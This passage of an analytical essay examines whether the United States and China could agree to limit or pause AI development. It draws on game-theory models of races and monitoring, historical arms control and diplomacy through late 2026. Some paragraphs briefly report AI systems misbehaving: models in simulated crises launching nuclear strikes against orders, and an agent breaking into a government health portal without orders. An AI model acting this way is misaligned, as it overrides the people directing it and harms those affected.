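Nuclear inspections developed somewhat like this. The International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on sites that countries had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gave inspectors wider access. The agency could extend its existing system because it already had inspectors, laboratories and legal agreements. But the gaps in that system had let Iraq hide its programme while inspectors were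 visiting its declared sites.

Countries can also test methods together before they agree on a treaty. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles of testing and revision, because the technology changes too quickly for a project of that length.

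Scher and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could begin with the largest sites. Countries might have ten days to declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, then another 30 days to declare those with more than 10,000, and would deal with smaller ones later. This would match the order in which inspectors can find the sites, but it would also give a government that wanted to cheat more time to move chips into secret data centres before anyone looked for them.

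## How a lead affects the chance that an agreement is made and kept

An agreement requires both governments to want it, as well as good inspections. If the leading country expects its lead to grow, it won't give it up without getting a lot in return, and the country behind won't want an agreement that keeps it there. Each could offer the other something. For example, the United States might sell China more chips during a pause, and China might promise not to use them for forbidden training. But such a promise is useful only if the country making it will still want to keep it after becoming stronger.

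### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. He showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to war. They may still fail to reach it because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, or because they can't commit to keeping the deal.

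A growing lead creates a commitment problem. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and the leader has a 60% chance of winning a war that would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 to the leader and 30 to the follower, so both would be better off with a split of 65 to 35.

Now suppose AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 95%. Fighting will then be worth 85 to the leader, so the follower can expect at most 15 from any later settlement. The leader would promise today to keep the split at 65 to 35 forever, but it would gain by breaking that promise once it was stronger. If the follower cares mainly about the long run, it does better by fighting now, which is worth 30 to it.

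A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. If the leader's chance of winning a war were about to fall from 60% to 50% as the follower caught up, the leader could still get up to 60 in a later settlement, more than the 50 it would get by fighting now. In this example, war becomes attractive only if the leader's chance of winning will fall by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides' combined costs are 20% of what they are fighting over. War between nuclear powers would cost far more, so only an extreme shift could justify it on this reasoning. But sabotage costs less than war, so a smaller shift could justify it.

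*Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the dangers of a race, and says it is especially plausible if a country can't credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and says the commitment problem is likely to contribute more to the risk of war.

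Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation, because anyone who cheats today loses the other side's cooperation tomorrow. Fearon illustrates how this can fail with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and repetition doesn't help because the victim won't be alive to retaliate. An AI agreement would have the same problem if one successful breakout gave the side that cheated a decisive strategic advantage. If leads erode, the victim can catch up and retaliate, so both sides have a reason to comply.

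### Racing when rivals know where they stand

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better information, but Fearon points out that it had no good way to share it. The Russians would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A government whose laboratories have a powerful unreleased model is in a similar position. Its rival may dismiss a claim to be ahead, and a demonstration would show the rival what is possible.

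A race to build a dangerous technology doesn't always become safer when the rivals know more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

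Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader's capability is greater by Δ, and the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore has no reason to compete when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* = Δ/*e*

If each team considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), a leader ahead by 0.9 accepts a 10% risk of disaster, and one ahead by 0.3 accepts a 70% risk. A close race is more dangerous because the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

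The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with *e* = 1, whose capabilities are random numbers within a given range. A wider range makes skill matter more and cutting corners matter less.

| Range of capabilities | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
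| 0 to 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take larger risks, but a weak team can win only if the other is also weak. When both capabilities are public, even two strong teams cut their precautions if they are close in capability. Public knowledge can be safer when there is less enmity between the teams. For example, if enmity (*e*) is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when both capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

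The highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in score))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 55% if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when *m* is higher, because a small sacrifice of safety does more to secure victory. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At low values, a state that learns it is far behind stops cutting corners, and two states that are close gain little by doing so.

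So the advice on transparency depends on how much a lead decides. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few months would decide everything, which means a high *m*, should worry that openness will make close rivals reckless, while anyone who thinks leads decide little should welcome openness. Inspections would also show each government how close the other was, which could make the race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

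Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet Union's stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the United States was far behind. The Americans built missiles quickly instead of giving up. By 1961 they had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. In the space race, by contrast, everyone could see that the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik first, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show that the effects are possible, but each fits other explanations too. The paper also treats South Africa's secret nuclear programme as an example of a small gap with a capable leader, which is hard to accept because South Africa's rivals included the superpowers.

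*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people developed AI less safely when they fell behind. In the mathematical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### When stopping is worth it

Whether rivals can stop racing depends on what each would prefer to do if the other stopped. According to *Against racing to AGI*, supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country prefers to race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a more hopeful case among companies rather than countries, in which the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits and each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.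 But if the companies can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out in case another stops first.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause is more easily stable when the winner's advantage is smaller. In its model, states race hard when they are sure superintelligence is possible and are not very afraid of catastrophe. The laggard becomes desperate and the frontrunner becomes self-confident. A pause is rational in more cases when states are moderately uncertain, because neither is sure that anyone can win.

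These models don't explain how long a pause could last. In a November 2026 working paper, Gan addresses this by combining a prisoner's dilemma with a model of how fast the follower catches up.

### How long the leader has to respond

If the follower secretly resumes during a pause, the leader's response window can't be longer than the follower's catch-up time. Gan's formula for that time, when the follower's own research runs at constant speed, can be written as

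ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *δ* is again the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. For the follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, *u* is 3.9 and *δ* is 13%. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute and AI improve, and a *δ* of 10.6% gives the same 12 months.

For followers that are six months behind and have been keeping pace with the leader, the constant-speed formula gives these times:

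| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time after the leader stops |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12 months |
| 94% | 18 months |

Copying slows down as the gap closes, so the leader has more time to respond to an imitator than to a rival that is equally far behind but has strong research of its own.

The table compares followers with the same lag, but for any one follower, faster diffusion shortens the catch-up time, so the leader still has reason to limit copying. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Better protection against theft and distillation would therefore give the leader more time, as would restrictions on the follower's own research.

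A leader could use its lead to work on safety without any agreement. In Gan's scenario, two countries that race at full speed face an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and works on safety, the chance falls to 29%, and if both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27%. An agreement adds little to a 12-month pause, but it lets the leader pause for longer without losing its lead. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the chance to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after a 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

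### What each country gains by cheating

In Gan's model, surviving is worth 1 to each country, and full control of the outcome is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. To get a country's payoff, Gan multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of what the country then has, then subtracts 0.8 if it develops AI or 0.2 if it pauses.

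| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| This country breaks out and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| This country waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it yields 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back.

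Monitoring changes this because the other country will respond if it discovers the breakout in time. It gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. A country that cheats then gets 1.0 if the other catches it in time and 3.2 if not. If the chance of timely detection is 32%, cheating is worth

0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5

which is the same as complying. Any higher chance makes cheating a bad bet. The required chance is this low because a cheat that gets caught loses 1.5 compared with complying, while one that succeeds gains only 0.7.

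But deterrence in this sense gives little protection if the follower breaks out anyway, because it would still have a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that wanted to reduce this to 10% would need about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. Under Gan's assumptions, that monitoring would cost 5.2, over three times the 1.5 the government gains from replacing the race with a pause. The agreement therefore relies on the follower making roughly the calculation in Gan's model.

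### Why the pause runs out of time

Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* per month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of a timely discovery is 1 − exp(−*mw*). For this chance to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. With the 12-month window at the start of the pause, one discovery every 31 months on average is enough.

Gan assumes that each country pays 27*m* for monitoring. Neither will pay more than its gain of 1.5, so *m* can't exceed 0.0556, or one discovery every 18 months. The shortest window that still allows an agreement is therefore

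0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months

As compute grows during the pause, a follower that breaks out later catches up faster. The same chance of detection then requires more monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of the monitoring needed | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
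| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, less than a third of the way through the five-year pause in Plan A. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but their losses from doing so would exceed their gains from the agreement. Gan contrasts this with the shifts in power that Powell (2006) studied. Here the capability gap stays the same, while every new chip increases both countries' ability to break out.

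Several changes would move the date when cooperation ends in Gan's example of a 36-month pause. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation would remain possible through month 31.8. By then, the pause is due to end before a new breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. Cooperation would end at month 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its programme, or if it could restart at once but compute doubled every three months instead of every six. An agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would remove the cause of the shrinking window.

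The countries could also agree to match each other's safety research and verify it. This makes the pause safer without making a breakout more attractive, so both can accept more monitoring. In Gan's example, matching safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5.

### Why near parity makes a pause harder

If the follower's own research is stronger, the leader has less time from the start. The table fixes the follower's lag at six months and gives the follower's research speed relative to the speed the leader would have at the same capability and date.

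| Follower's research speed compared with the leader's | Response window at the start | When cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months | It can't begin |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could begin even then if monitoring cost half as much, but it would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

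China is probably closer to the middle rows than to the main example. The follower in Gan's main example does as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, while China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute, so China would have about 38% of the US speed, and cooperation would end somewhere between months 2.5 and 8. This comparison is rough because national totals don't show how much compute goes to frontier research.

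If two countries have equal capabilities, either would be ahead as soon as it broke out of an agreement, and no amount of monitoring could prevent that. The prospects for cooperation then depend on how large a decisive lead has to be. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, an agreement can't begin at Gan's monitoring cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

A more dominant leader can make agreement harder. In Gan's main example, each country gets half the control if both race. If the leader would instead get 55%, cooperation ends in month 10.8, and if it would get 60%, in month 2.9. By the same formulas, an agreement couldn't begin if the leader would get more than about 62%. The follower gains less from a pause that preserves such an unequal division, so it is more tempted to break out. A large lead gives the leader more time to respond, but if the lead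 also decides who would win the race, the follower is less willing to accept a freeze.

### How far the dates can be trusted

Gan says there is no evidence to base the values for survival and control on, and he chose the other payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. So month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from growing compute and doesn't depend on the payoffs.

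The risks that Gan uses in the game are also milder than those in the rest of his scenario, where a 36-month pause leaves a 2.3% chance of catastrophe and racing from the start carries an 80% chance. With those figures, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe, so its threat to restart isn't credible and monitoring can't deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where developing AI at full speed carries a 25% risk, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately. A higher risk of catastrophe gives governments more reason to pause, but if the risk is too high, the threat to restart is less likely to deter cheating.

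In the game, Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, which many people consider the main obstacle to arms control. Suppose each country valued the harm from revealing secrets at 0.3, a fifth of what it gains from the pause. That would leave 1.2 to cover monitoring, and cooperation would end around month 12. If the harm exceeded 0.64, there would be no agreement.

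The result also depends on what a successful breakout achieves. Gan assumes that the follower gains something as soon as it passes the paused leader, for instance by using its better AI before the leader recovers. But once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and in the main example the restarted leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first. If only reaching the top first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The agreement would then have to deter the leader, which would need 18 months to reach the top in secret if it started when the pause began, and 6.5 months if it started in month 24.

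Gan also treats each review of the agreement separately, but he suggests that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier because both countries would have more to lose by cheating. Renewal helps if the country that suffers a breakout can recover and punish the other, but not if the breakout settles the contest, as in Fearon's gunslinger example.

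## What governments have agreed to so far

No government has agreed to a pause, so Gan's question of how long one could last is still hypothetical. By 4 December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and major military operations. They had not agreed to limit how capable AI systems may become.

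### From Woodside to Lima

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel. The two leaders agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, which set no limits on either side and required only officials' time.

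American officials arrived in Geneva in May 2024 with high hopes for the first session. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and quickly turned to American export controls.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave two explanations for this reaction. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said they cared less than Americans did about artificial general intelligence, so losing control of it seemed abstract to them. A suspicious government might want concessions on chips before it discussed limits, while an unworried one would need evidence of danger.

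Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and reached the first agreement that restricted anything. The Los Angeles Times summarises it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by CCTV News, China's state broadcaster, gives a narrower wording, in which people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Under this wording, AI could still analyse signs of an attack and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order.

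This difference could matter in practice. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2022 American strategy to connect the armed forces' command networks and use AI to sort incoming information for commanders. The strategy includes bringing nuclear command and communications into the same system. That is compatible with a promise that people will decide whether to launch, but hard to reconcile with keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether.

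Neither country can check whether the other keeps the promise. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors used radiation detectors to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the similar SS-25, whose warhead gave off a different pattern of neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that AI gives off no comparable signal. Even an inspector inside a command centre couldn't tell how much a program had influenced an officer's decision. Governments have accepted bans without verification before, with mixed results. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a working inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

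The Lima promise may hold anyway, because neither government much wanted to do what it forbids. In one experiment that Fujimoto and Benz cite, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. In a later experiment with 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. These were older models in artificial settings, but the results help to explain why a government would want a person to make the decision whatever its rival did. The promise would be harder to keep if a government feared that a first strike could destroy its command system, because automatic retaliation would then be more tempting.

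### How the talks resumed

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but he says it showed little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in both countries. American officials told the Los Angeles Times about quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI.

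The timing fits Sullivan's second explanation better than his first, because the evidence of danger had become much stronger. But the United States had also loosened its chip controls in January, so China may have had less reason to suspect a trap.

Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a race with only one winner. By November, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Both could be right as long as the talks do not reduce that lead. Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

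A false alarm about a cargo ship may have added urgency to the talks between the United States and China. In September CNN reported that an AI chatbot had led American forces to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business site, says that the ship was Chinese and that aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The commentary links the episode to the agreement the two governments announced a week later. Neither government has made that connection, and they had been discussing a channel since at least May.

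### The dialogue and the incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session of the new dialogue in New York on 20 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and the two countries would set up a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms.

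The White House said the dialogue was meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a fact sheet quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, added that it must not "drift toward global governance". According to the Huxiu commentary, the American trade representative said chip export controls weren't on the agenda. In Geneva, Chinese officials had turned the conversation to those controls, but this time China accepted a dialogue and a channel that left them out. Accepting was easier because neither the dialogue nor the channel prevents China from building better models.

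Neither government has publicly defined an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. According to the Huxiu commentary, the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was serious enough, and China wanted equal rights in making that decision.

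Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that for a channel to work, each government would have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. The 1963 hotline was simpler because it only had to carry messages that the leaders chose to send.

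One likely use of the channel is to warn another country that an AI agent has broken into its computers without orders, as one of OpenAI's agents did to an Australian government health portal. If an American agent shut down a Chinese hospital this way, a quick warning might keep China from treating it as an attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so China would want evidence, such as records of what the agent did. Those records could reveal what the model can do. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The leader may be more reluctant than the follower to share such records, because the follower most wants to learn about the leader's best models.

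It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. CCTV News quoted Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, as saying he understood it had begun operating by early October. But Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This would bring the talks closer to capability, but the governments could compare tests without agreeing on what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. An exchange could also help the follower improve its models, since developers can use good tests to find out what to work on next.

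### Human control of military decisions

On 16 November the United States tightened its chip controls, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him first applying this to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The second version would allow thousands of drones to choose their own targets if a person had ordered the operation, whereas the first would rule out even one.

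No published text settles the question. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that none of the written statements from the meeting included the agreement. China's official news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Without a text, neither government could easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement, even if it could see what the other was doing.

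The false report about the cargo ship shows that requiring human involvement might achieve little. People took part throughout, from the analyst who used the chatbot to the commanders who sent the aircraft. The operation stopped because someone checked the evidence. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

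Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, although he had previously argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site UDN. As of 4 December, neither government seems to have confirmed that the session took place or announced a result.

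### Why the agreements leave the lead alone

Bessent said the agreement on human control had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The earlier agreements also did nothing to change the gap between the two countries.

Chris McGuire thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage now. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has good reason to refuse a freeze. The Huxiu commentary describes the gap as almost gone. It cites Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and where the best American model would beat the best Chinese one only about 55% of the time. Such votes are a poor measure of performance on harder work, where tests have found larger gaps,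 but they may still influence what people in China think the country would give up by accepting a freeze.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, describes Chinese researchers as gloomier. He says Mythos impressed many of them "to the point of despair", and that some leading researchers have said they may never catch up. If China's leaders shared that view, a mutual freeze ought to attract them. They might refuse one because they are more optimistic than their researchers, or because they don't trust the United States to comply. They may also care more about using AI throughout the economy than about having the best model, as Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thinks.

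American officials, for their part, suspect that China will use its position as the follower to demand concessions. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now believes China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an Obama-era cybersecurity agreement disadvantaged American companies. A proposal that the United States give up part of its lead in chips would meet the same objection.

None of this shows how either government would respond to a serious offer to limit AI capability. As far as is publicly known, neither has made the other such an offer.

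### Autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a remotely operated drone may not count as autonomous, because a person can still choose its targets, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI. The laws of war already apply to all these weapons. Governments disagree about whether to add specific bans and whether to make them binding.

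Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on what a new instrument might contain, but not on its legal status. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other organisations, asked the members to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Instead, on 21 November, the members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026 and that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote in October. But the convention works by consensus, so a few members can block what most governments want.

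The talks have not yet limited any weapon. A ban would be hard to verify, because the same drone may be able to fly with or without an operator, and outsiders often can't tell how much a person controlled an attack. The countries that expected to be best at such weapons would also lose the most from a ban, and the consensus rule lets each of them veto it. Fujimoto and Benz also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's 2023 concern that AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating.

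### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports no agreed successor that includes China. American officials want China to join one. The Pentagon projects that China will have 1,000 nuclear warheads by the end of the decade (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*).

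China has consistently refused three-way talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

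McGuire's argument would predict that China will refuse a cap on AI until it has caught up, and China's position on nuclear weapons is similar. The United States was also slow to accept limits when it was ahead. In Fujimoto and Benz's account, it tried to lock in its nuclear advantage in the 1940s and 1950s, and the main treaties with the Soviet Union came after much of that advantage had disappeared. One exception was the partial test ban, which the two countries signed in 1963 while the United States still had far more weapons. Rough equality isn't enough to preserve an agreement. New START expired even though the American and Russian arsenals were similar in size and both countries had long experience of counting each other's missiles.

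If limits on AI capability also had to wait until the United States and China were roughly equal, they would begin when, according to Gan's model, a pause is hardest to police.
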